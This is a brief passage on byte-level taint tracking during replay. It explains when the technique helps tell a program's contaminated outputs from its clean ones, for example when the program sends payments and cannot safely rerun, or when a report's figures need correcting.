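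If a program cannot safely run again, perhaps because it sends payments, or if its original inputs survive only in a recording, byte-level tracking during a replay may be the only way to tell its contaminated outputs from its clean ones. Byte-level tracking is also useful when an output is too valuable to discard, since the tags can show which figures in a long report need correcting.
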